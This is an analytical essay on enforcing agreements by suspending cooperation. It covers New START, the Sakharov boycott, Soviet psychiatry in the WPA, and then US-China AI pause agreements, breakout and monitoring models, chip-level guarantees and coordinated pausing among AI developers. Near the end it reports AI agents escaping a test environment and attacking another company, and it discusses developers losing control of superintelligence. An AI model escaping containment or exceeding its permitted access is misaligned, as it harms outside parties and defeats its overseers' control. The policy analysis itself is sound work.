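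The United States also softened its own measure in May 2023, when it published the overall totals for its forces to promote transparency. These totals were a small part of the data it was withholding. The treaty had only 32 months left to run when the second set of measures began, so returning to it became less valuable each month.

The same measures might work when relations are better, if a government had stopped sending data to save itself trouble or to hide a small advantage but still wanted the other side's data. New START is a harsh test because Russia was holding out over the war in Ukraine, which mattered more to it than missile data.

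### What the two sides could no longer see

In January 2025, the State Department reported high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits during 2024. Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but the department could not determine whether it had. The department added that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty and that it did not think the violations threatened American security.

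The United States did not lose Russian data by withholding its own, because Russia had already stopped sending any. A government that suspends verification first is worse off, because it can expect to lose the other side's data in return and then has to judge compliance from whatever information is left. Russia lost much of its view of American forces this way from June 2023, although it presumably learned something from published American figures.

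Revoking the Russian inspectors' visas also had a drawback. Russia had complained that its inspectors couldn't travel, and the United States had replied that they were free to come. The revocation made the complaint true and added a step to resuming inspections.

### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and wanted a new one, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). His officials wanted limits that also covered China's weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones. So by the time the treaty ended, the United States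 no longer wanted the arrangement its countermeasures had aimed to restore.

After the treaty lapsed, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. Each country now has to judge the other's compliance mainly by satellite. NTI, an arms control advocacy group, points out that the US government no longer has to certify each year that its satellites are good enough to do this, because that requirement ended with the treaty.

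Satellites are least useful for detecting the change either side could make fastest, which is loading stored warheads onto missiles it has already deployed. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States began a race to do this. A country that loaded extra warheads while claiming to keep the limits might achieve a breakout, a violation that gives a lasting advantage before the other side can respond. Withholding data in response would then come too late to matter.

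In August 2026 Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing to discuss the limits under current conditions. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and made no commitment to cut their arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026) explains that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

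### Scientific exchange and the exile of Sakharov

Sakharov helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights. On 22 January 1980, police stopped the car taking him to work, and KGB officers got in and had him driven to the prosecutor's office, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980), a record kept by Soviet dissidents. The government exiled him to Gorky, a city off limits to foreign reporters, where he spent nearly seven years.

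American scientists threatened to cut back exchanges before they did so. In the days after the arrest, 85 physicists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that exchanges would suffer badly unless the government reversed the banishment, The Harvard Crimson reported. In February the council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new projects for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that the first conference affected was one on lasers in Arizona, to which 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists had been invited. The academy later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

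The council worded its demand softly in a telegram to Moscow. It expressed its "profound hope" that the Soviet authorities would protect Sakharov's safety and freedom of movement, and hoped that circumstances would soon allow the full programme to resume. Soviet officials could not easily tell from this wording whether they had to let him go home or only treat him better in Gorky.

They also had reason to doubt that freeing Sakharov would restore all cooperation. Before his exile, the US government had already deferred high-level scientific exchanges over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Physics Today. Releasing him would not have settled that dispute.

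### What the scientists on each side lost

Soviet scientists probably had more to lose from the suspension. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of the exchanges by the American academy's research arm, cites a 1977 review that found Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned. But the Americans gained access to people, laboratories and data that Soviet secrecy otherwise kept from them, and they used the exchanges to ask about imprisoned scientists.

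The academy left much of the cooperation in place. It let individual scientists decide whether to make or receive visits, and these continued. Visits had fallen from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, but according to the history, this was because of American budget cuts. The academy also exempted new talks on arms control, which it considered too important to stop.

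The Soviet leadership wanted those talks. Secret papers in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show that the Communist Party's Central Committee Secretariat approved preliminary discussions in December 1980. The Soviet academy had told the party that an American academy official saw such talks as one way to restore the meetings the American side had broken off. The exemption is easy to defend because nuclear war was at stake, but it also let Moscow have the contact it most wanted without doing anything for Sakharov.

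Pressure on the Soviet academy also reached the wrong people, because the party and the KGB decided where Sakharov lived. When the American academy later asked about other persecuted scientists, Soviet academy leaders said they would intervene only for people who had worked for their academy. Fewer than 10 percent of the scientists on the American lists had worked there.

### Why Sakharov came home

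The order of events makes it less likely that the suspension caused Sakharov's release. The American academy restored broad cooperation in 1985, while Sakharov was still in Gorky and more than a year before he was released. Its council had concluded that its contacts had withered so far that it could no longer hope to influence human rights cases through the Soviet academy. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, telephoned Sakharov in December 1986 and told him that he could return to Moscow.

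The suspension might still have mattered indirectly, because Gorbachev wanted the trust of Western scientists and governments and may have remembered how they reacted in 1980. But he was also loosening censorship and seeking arms agreements, and releasing Sakharov served both policies. Nothing in these accounts shows that he was trying to prevent another boycott.

Sakharov wrote in *Sakharov: Years in Exile* that the intervention of the American academy's president, Philip Handler, and others "might have forestalled further steps against me". He was describing the protests of the first two weeks, before the council voted to suspend anything. The protests may have protected him from something worse than exile, such as prison, but they did not bring him home.

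The National Research Council finds that its academy influenced human rights most directly in about 1988, after cooperation had resumed. At a press conference in Moscow with his American counterpart, the president of the Soviet academy admitted that many scientists had been treated improperly. The Soviet government had changed course by then, so the admission doesn't prove that renewed contact worked better than suspension. It gives some support to the council's worry in 1985 that an academy without contacts had no one to persuade.

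### Soviet psychiatry and the World Psychiatric Association

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies, faced an abuse that was much easier to disguise than Sakharov's exile to Gorky, which anyone could confirm. Soviet authorities sent some dissidents to psychiatric hospitals, where doctors held and medicated them as if they were insane. Soviet psychiatrists defined schizophrenia very broadly, including a "sluggish" form whose supposed signs could include a stubborn wish to reform society. Foreign psychiatrists who doubted a diagnosis could rarely examine the patient, so they could not easily tell whether the doctor was incompetent or following a political order.

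Most of the evidence came out through dissidents and emigrants. In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent Western psychiatrists copies of official reports on several people in hospital, but the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) took no action at its congress that year. In 1977 the WPA condemned the Soviet abuse of psychiatry by 90 votes to 88. American psychiatrists later examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a former Soviet general whom Soviet doctors had declared insane, and found no mental illness.

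By early 1983 several national societies, including the British and the American, wanted the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) to suspend or expel the Soviet society at its congress in Vienna that summer. The Soviet society resigned before the vote. The congress then resolved that the WPA would welcome the society back, but first expected evidence that the political abuse of psychiatry was diminishing.

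The resolution made the resignation close to a reciprocal suspension, since the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) was now offering to resume the relationship on stated terms. Resuming it could help Soviet psychiatrists regain their standing abroad and allow the WPA to claim once more that it represented psychiatrists everywhere.

For several years the offer had little visible effect. Then, under Gorbachev, the Soviet government began to release dissidents from the hospitals. In 1988 it moved the most notorious hospitals from the interior ministry to the health ministry and gave patients new legal protections. It was also seeking Western agreement to hold a human rights conference in Moscow, which gave Soviet diplomats their own reason to settle the dispute.

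After long negotiations with the State Department, the Soviet government admitted a delegation of American psychiatrists and other experts in February 1989. They interviewed 27 current and former patients chosen by the American side and concluded that the Soviet authorities had confined people without serious mental disorders for political reasons. The delegation represented the US government, not the WPA, but its report came out in July, three months before the WPA was due to vote on readmission. The report was based on the kind of direct examinations that the WPA had lacked in 1983.

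At the congress in Athens that October, a Soviet delegate acknowledged that earlier political conditions had allowed doctors to abuse psychiatry, including for political reasons. The WPA readmitted the society the same day, on conditions that included an outside review and possible suspension if the abuse continued. Some members had opposed readmission because psychiatrists who had defended the old system still held senior posts. Their objection was reasonable, because the WPA gave up much of its leverage by restoring membership before its own inspectors visited in 1991.

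Political change at home probably explains most of the releases, which began well before Athens and also freed other political prisoners. The admission is easier to attribute to the WPA, because the leaders of Soviet psychiatry had denied the abuse for nearly two decades and their delegation publicly acknowledged it when readmission depended on doing so. The diplomats' wish for better relations with the West also contributed.

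The earlier condition for compliance, b ≤ δw, shows how the same offer could fail in 1983 and succeed in 1989. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that confining dissidents was at first worth 3 a year to the Soviet government and membership only 1. The government would have refused, because 3 is above the limit of 0.8. If Gorbachev's reforms cut the value of confining dissidents to 0.5 and raised that of membership to 2, the limit would be 1.6 and the government would accept.

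A party that suspends cooperation but keeps open its offer to resume may therefore get what it wants from a later government. The WPA could wait six years because its members lost little from the absence of Soviet colleagues. The American academy lost more by waiting, because it hoped to use its Soviet contacts to help persecuted scientists. It resumed cooperation before it could learn what a reforming government might have conceded to get the meetings back.

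## Agreements between states on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither has promised to limit what it builds. If they did agree on limits, either could try to enforce them by threatening to withhold something the other valued. But a state that expects to achieve a breakout and gain a lasting advantage may not care what cooperation it loses, a difficulty that prisoner exchanges did not have.

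### What one state could withhold

| Practice | Who values it | What stopping it would cost the suspender | Its state in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Both states | Warnings it may need itself | Announced, apparently not yet working |
| Sales of American AI chips | China and American chipmakers | Revenue | Limited, with few Chinese orders |
| Safety research and testing methods | Both states | A more dangerous rival | Some exchange planned |
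| Other AI technology | Mainly the state that is behind | The restraint it got in return | No agreement to share |

The White House announced the incident channel and a dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, on 25 September, after President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After meeting Xi again on 19 November, Trump announced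 "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government appears to have said that the channel is open.

Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to use the channel to report accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to use it is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

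Chan's example also suggests why suspending the channel would be a poor choice. A government that closed it would probably stop receiving warnings as well as sending them, perhaps during a crisis when it needed them. Failing to warn a hospital of an attack could also breach a duty to its patients, and the stoppage would then no longer count as a reciprocal suspension. The US National Academy of Sciences made a similar judgement in 1980, when it exempted arms control talks from its boycott of Soviet scientists.

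The United States already withholds its best AI chips from China. Bessent said that China could buy nothing more advanced than Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, and was ordering few of those while it tried to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits, which also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States has not publicly promised to sell better chips if China keeps a stated norm, so this is not a reciprocal suspension.

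If it did make that promise, the small number of orders suggests that China might not give up much in return. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, so better ones could still tempt it. But a state needs advanced chips for a breakout, so if the United States resumed sales as a reward for compliance, it would make the next violation easier.

A state that withholds safety research from a rival could endanger itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that pauses AI development for a year while its rival continues. In one version of this invented scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 94 percent if the rival relies only on its own safety work and 47 percent if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

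### Why breakout defeats an ordinary suspension

Ending cooperation deters a violation only if the violator will still need the cooperation afterwards. Suppose a practice is worth 2 per period to the target and the discount factor δ is 0.8. Cooperation from the next period on is then worth 8 today. If the target expects a breakout to be worth 10, it will break the agreement even if it is certain to lose the practice for good. The Confederacy gained labour by enslaving captured soldiers, but that gain was not going to win the war, so it still needed to get its own men back.

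Weak detection also matters more when a state attempts a breakout, because the state only has to stay hidden until its advantage is secure. Even a low detection rate eventually exposes a target that keeps breaking a norm.

An effective response to cheating must remove the cheater's advantage in time. If two states have agreed to pause AI development and one cheats, the obvious tit-for-tat response is for the other to restart its own programme.

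### The game in *Agreements Have a Clock*

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a pause between a leading country and a follower. Each either pauses or secretly advances. The table gives the payoffs in his main example, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

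In this example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are:

- Both pause and share control equally: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- One breaks out and takes full control: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
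- Both race and share control equally: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- One waits while the other breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other country advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, though they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

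Monitoring can remove the incentive to break out of an agreement. If a country catches its rival breaking out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. A country that tries to break out gains 0.7 if it escapes detection (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). Complying is at least as good if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

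How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window, the time in which the other country can still act. Let D be the window in months, and let f be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−fD), which reaches 32 percent when

f = 0.383/D.

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Each country loses 27f from monitoring, where f is the number of findings per month, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month.

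### How growing computing power shortens the window

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At first, most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries, but it has less left to learn from them as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months to respond, assuming it can restart at once.

The two countries stop developing more capable AI during the pause, but they keep installing chips, so their total computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a secret programme could run. The follower needs less and less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

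| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At the start of the pause, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by about 0.86, to 1.64. By month 24 the reduction is 1.80, which leaves 0.70, less than the 1.0 from racing. The two countries could still deter cheating, but both would rather race than accept that much monitoring. The shortest window at which they still prefer the pause is 6.89 months, which they reach 18.9 months into the pause.

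This date is sensitive to the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the assumed monitoring cost the two could not sustain a pause at all.

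The countries can lengthen the agreement by matching their safety research, because this makes the pause safer and so more valuable. In Gan's illustration, matched research cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. This raises the payoff from the pause to 2.6, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

Gan doesn't claim to forecast how long a real treaty would last. He chose the values for survival and control without evidence, and he assumed how long the follower would have to respond to a breakout by the leader. He also assumed that every finding is true, so neither country in the model ever restarts because of a false alarm.

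The main example may also exaggerate what a breakout achieves, because being overtaken during the pause counts as losing the contest. In the same simulation, a leader that did nothing until the scheduled restart at month 36 would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. A breakout by the follower would then matter only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead. The general point about the window doesn't depend on these numbers, because a pause that freezes research but lets chips accumulate will usually make a later violation faster. This suggests limiting new chips as well as research.

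### If both governments fear the technology itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for a race to superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Those who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same assumption makes a race extremely dangerous. Rivals might attack before the project succeeded. The developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if the developer kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

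They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, but would race if it thought the other was racing. Verification is then easier, because it has to reassure governments that already want to comply.

Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent even if only one country advances. A breakout is then worth 2.2, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and a government should hold back if it is at least 67 percent sure that the other will too. If they put the chance at 60 percent whether one or both advance, a government needs to be only about 13 percent sure. Severe danger can therefore reduce how reliable verification needs to be, provided both governments recognise the danger.

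Katzke and Futerman give an example of how distrust can still cause a race. The United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that puts its own survival first will then build superintelligence. Inspections that cut the risk of China building one below 10 percent would reverse this decision.

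Public statements are limited evidence that Washington and Beijing see the danger alike. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged Trump to help keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump said super intelligence "may be too super". Bessent reported that the two sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he also called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Worrying about losing control of its own AI gives a government a reason to slow down, but it has a reason to stay ahead if it worries mainly about its rival's AI.

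Governments that disagree about the risk of advancing alone can restart a race. Suppose one puts the risk at 40 percent and the other at 20 percent, low enough that the second still prefers a breakout to mutual restraint. The first, expecting this, will race too unless monitoring can deter the second.

Severe danger can also weaken deterrence. In Gan's main example, a country that catches its rival cheating restarts because racing is better than waiting. If a race had more than a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the other numbers stayed the same, waiting would be better, and the rival could cheat without fear of a response. When Gan uses the risks from his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the threat to restart is not believable until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Under those risks, the agreement can last only from month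 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear of the technology therefore helps most when it makes both governments unwilling to break out even if the other keeps waiting.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leading state could also start a new form of cooperation that it could later suspend. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It compares this bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this partly to the civilian help and partly to other causes, such as allies' promises of protection.

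In the model, each side's research advances unpredictably and adds to a stock of knowledge. Some new technologies harm both sides when first used, and the first side to develop transformative AI gains a large prize at the other's expense. Sharing knowledge keeps the two sides from duplicating each other's discoveries and reduces the pressure to use new technology before it is safe.

Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work. If the leader pays every year, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. The leader therefore has a continuing reason to share, which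 gives the laggard an assurance that a promise of money does not.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard matters for the same reason. If the laggard is too far behind, its threat to race is weak and the leader may not bother to share. If it is almost level, it has a good chance of winning and may demand too much in return for giving up the race. So when the prize for coming first is high, the bargain may work only if the gap is moderate. When small advances in AI bring little benefit, however, a leader that is far ahead may be able to discourage the laggard from competing.

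Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. A leader could hide some discoveries, but probably not those it was selling as products. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular results on a schedule. A schedule would suit reciprocal suspension because the leader could delay the next release if it suspected a violation, and would have risked only what it had already shared. But the delay would give the laggard a reason to race again.

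Sharing technology keeps the follower strong enough to hold the leader to the bargain, but in Gan's model it can also shorten the time the leader has to respond to a breakout. In Gan's example, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's discoveries lengthens that time from 12 months to nearly 15. The leader would have to share technology that is useful but doesn't bring the follower closer to a breakout. That may be hard, because AI systems that write ordinary software can also help to build better AI. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, since they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

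VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it may be unwilling to accept a bargain that leaves it behind.

### Inspections and hardware limits

Other designs rely less on what one state can withhold. Gan describes Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. They would declare their computing power, train models only in audited data centres and let inspectors count their chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a similar draft agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the two countries would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban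 some research.

Inspections would raise the detection rate, and tracking chips could also slow the build-up that shortens the response window. But a state can still refuse inspections, as Russia did under New START. Inspectors may also learn secrets. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this risk, although he cites earlier work suggesting that it is one reason arms control is rare.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the limits into the chips. A protected processor alongside each AI chip would either prove how its owner had used the chip or block forbidden uses. Blocking has an advantage against breakout because it can stop a violation before anyone has to detect it and decide how to respond.

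Each state would first have to trust that the other had not hidden a weakness in the processor. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest designing it together, or having each side supply its own processor and shutting the chip down if the two give different results. Inspectors would oversee the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. But someone trying to smuggle out a powerful model might need to compromise only one device, which the sample would almost certainly miss. Existing chips without the processor would also need to be registered and watched.

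Aarne and Petrie assume that some form of retaliation would deter tampering once it could be detected, so hardware doesn't remove the need for a response. But it could provide a better response than suspending cooperation. If each chip needed a regularly renewed operating licence, an international body could refuse to renew the licences of a state that broke the agreement. The state would then lose computing power it needed to complete the breakout, rather than cooperation it could do without afterwards. Governments would be wary of joining, however, because a false accusation or a hidden flaw in the licensing system could shut down their own data centres.

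## Norms among AI developers

An AI developer that wants a rival to keep a safety norm has little it can usefully withhold. Much of what developers could share for safety also protects the public, so withholding it could hurt people outside the dispute. In the United States, developers that agreed among themselves to stop cooperating with a rival could also break antitrust law. Detecting violations may be getting easier, because in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

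### What outsiders can see of three norms

A developer might want its rivals to test models before release, report incidents honestly and pause when a model reaches an agreed level of danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 percent agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and 93 percent thought they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

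Outsiders can read the test results a company publishes and test a model themselves once it is on sale, but they can't easily tell whether the company left out a bad result or whether its staff were using the model before the tests were finished.

Incidents are easiest for outsiders to detect when they damage someone else's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outside victim could have reported them. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and the number depends on what counts as an incident.

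A pause is the hardest of the three to check. Anyone can see that a company has stopped releasing models, but it may still be training the next one.

### Why developers might break norms they agree with

Researchers at OpenAI described the underlying problem: a company that takes extra time over safety may lose the advantage of being first to market, so each may cut corners even if all would prefer to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each matches part of the prisoner's dilemma tabulated earlier, in which a player gets 4 if both cooperate, 6 for defecting alone, 0 for cooperating alone and 1 if both defect. The examples come from OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

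| Factor | Effect in the prisoner's dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises the expected chance that the other side cooperates | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | Raises the 4 | Companies meet to discuss fraud and other risks they all face |
| Low exposure | Raises the 0 | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that uses lead is little threat there |
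| Low advantage | Lowers the 6 | A USB connector that ignores the standard won't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 1 | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up a body to evaluate its plants |

The factors reinforce one another. With the original numbers, a company that plays only once should defect however much it trusts its rival. If the reward for defecting alone fell from 6 to 3, the company should cooperate when it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. If the reward for cooperating alone also rose from 0 to 0.5, that threshold would drop to 33 percent.

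Reciprocal suspension would work mainly by making defection less advantageous, since a violator would lose some other benefit. But according to OpenAI's summary, when one company loses trust and stops cooperating, others may follow. A suspension that rivals misread could start such a series of withdrawals.

Askell and colleagues also accept that being first may not be worth much, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, developers are less tempted to skip tests, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter them.

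### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, turned the general case for cooperation into a procedure with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models, the most capable ones, for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
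4. The developer investigates the capability and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The third step makes companies pause even though they have broken no rule, so the pause is a precaution, not a penalty. A developer that ignored the warning and kept training would gain ground on those that stopped. By default, the scheme has no monitoring or enforcement and relies on developers' goodwill. Alaga and Schuett suggest adding whistleblower programmes, outside investigators or binding contracts. The other developers could also use reciprocal suspension, withholding some separate benefit from the holdout until it paused.

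Any such penalty would need a clear rule to enforce. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. A company could honestly believe that a rival's failed test was not relevant to its own model, and a suspension would then punish it for a disagreement about definitions.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, each sign a contract with the same auditor, or pause because the law requires it.

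### What a developer could withhold

A practice is worth suspending only if the target values it, the public can do without it for a while, and the suspending party can legally stop it. The table applies these tests to four practices, assuming that developers already engage in them and that one company acts alone. The judgements are inferences from what each practice does.

| Practice | Would the target miss it? | Could it stop without harming the public? | Could one company lawfully stop it? |
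|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging warnings about threats and vulnerabilities | Probably a lot | No, because attackers could use what the target doesn't know | Usually, unless a law or contract requires the warning |
| Testing one another's models | Somewhat, though the tests also show a rival its weaknesses | Doubtful, because dangerous faults could go unnoticed | Usually |
| Sharing evaluation methods | Less if it has good methods of its own | Doubtful, because its tests could get worse | Usually |
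| Selling access to models | Only if it lacks a good substitute | Often, though its customers might lose a service | Usually, if contracts allow, but with more risk for a dominant supplier |

Developers could exchange warnings directly or through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. One company might discover a trick that makes several companies' chatbots explain how to build a weapon. If it hid this from a rival that had skipped its safety tests, it would endanger the weapon's possible victims. They would suffer for someone else's violation, as captives do when armies stop exchanging prisoners.

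If a developer stopped testing a rival's models, or withheld better test methods, to pressure the rival into being safer, it would make the rival less safe. Ending the tests would also remove evidence of whether the rival had started to comply.

Suspending commercial access looks more promising because the harm is mostly financial. But a leading developer can use its own models, so it would lose little if a competitor refused to sell to it. A small company that builds its product on someone else's model could lose most of its business. The threat would therefore work best against companies that are unlikely to be building the most dangerous systems. If the supplier has a competing product, it might also gain the target's customers, which would give the target reason to doubt that access would ever return.

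Joint research that isn't urgent may be better to suspend than any of the four. One developer could decline to start new joint projects while all of them kept sending each other warnings and finished safety methods, much as the US National Academy of Sciences exempted arms control talks from its boycott. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research because it helps companies to cooperate, and it would also give them something to withdraw. But a company may value joint research far less than an early release, and a developer that expected a breakout would hardly value it at all.

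### Why acting together is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", even if the companies had a good motive. These include agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a coordinated pause as such an agreement.

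Section 1 usually leaves a company that acts alone free to pause or to refuse to deal with a rival, because it has made no agreement. The main exception is a company with monopoly power, which other antitrust rules restrain. California will have its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), so a dominant developer that cut off a competitor could also face a challenge there.

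Companies that agree to cut off a rival may be running an illegal boycott. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, cites *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Their refusal closely resembled reciprocal suspension, but a court might treat AI developers more leniently because they would be demanding safer conduct rather than higher fees.

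Safety has failed as a defence before, however. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its members should not bid against one another because competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But even a company that expected to win might not want to go through years of litigation and risk having to pay three times the damage it had caused.

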